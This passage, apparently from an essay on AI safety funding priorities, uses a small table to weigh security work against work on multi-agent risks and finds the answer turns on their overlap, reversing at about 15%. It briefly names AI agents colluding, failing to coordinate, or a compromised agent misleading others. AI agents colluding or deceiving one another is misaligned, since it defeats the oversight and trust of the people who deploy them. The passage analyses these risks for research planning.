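Another unit of security work is worth $1 + sm$, because it reduces the security risk and also helps a little with the multi-agent problem.

| Share of security work that also helps | Value of another unit on multi-agent risks | Value of another unit on security | Verdict |
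|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0 | 1.0 | Neglected |
| 10% | 1.5 | 1.15 | Neglected |
| 20% | 1.0 | 1.2 | Justifiably deprioritized |
| 40% | 0.6 | 1.24 | Justifiably deprioritized |

The conclusion reverses at an overlap of about 15%. Two people who agree on the importance of both risks, the money spent on each and the shape of the returns could still reach opposite conclusions if one thinks the overlap is 10% and the other thinks it is 20%.

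The overlap is probably low for collusion and failed coordination, since perfectly secure agents can still collude or fail to coordinate. It is probably higher for attacks in which one compromised agent misleads others, where access controls help directly. To narrow the range, researchers could build groups of agents with and without standard security measures, give them the same tasks, and compare how often the groups fail. The case for separate work on multi-agent risks would be stronger if the security measures prevented only a few of the failures. If they prevented most, the \$10 million should probably stay in security.
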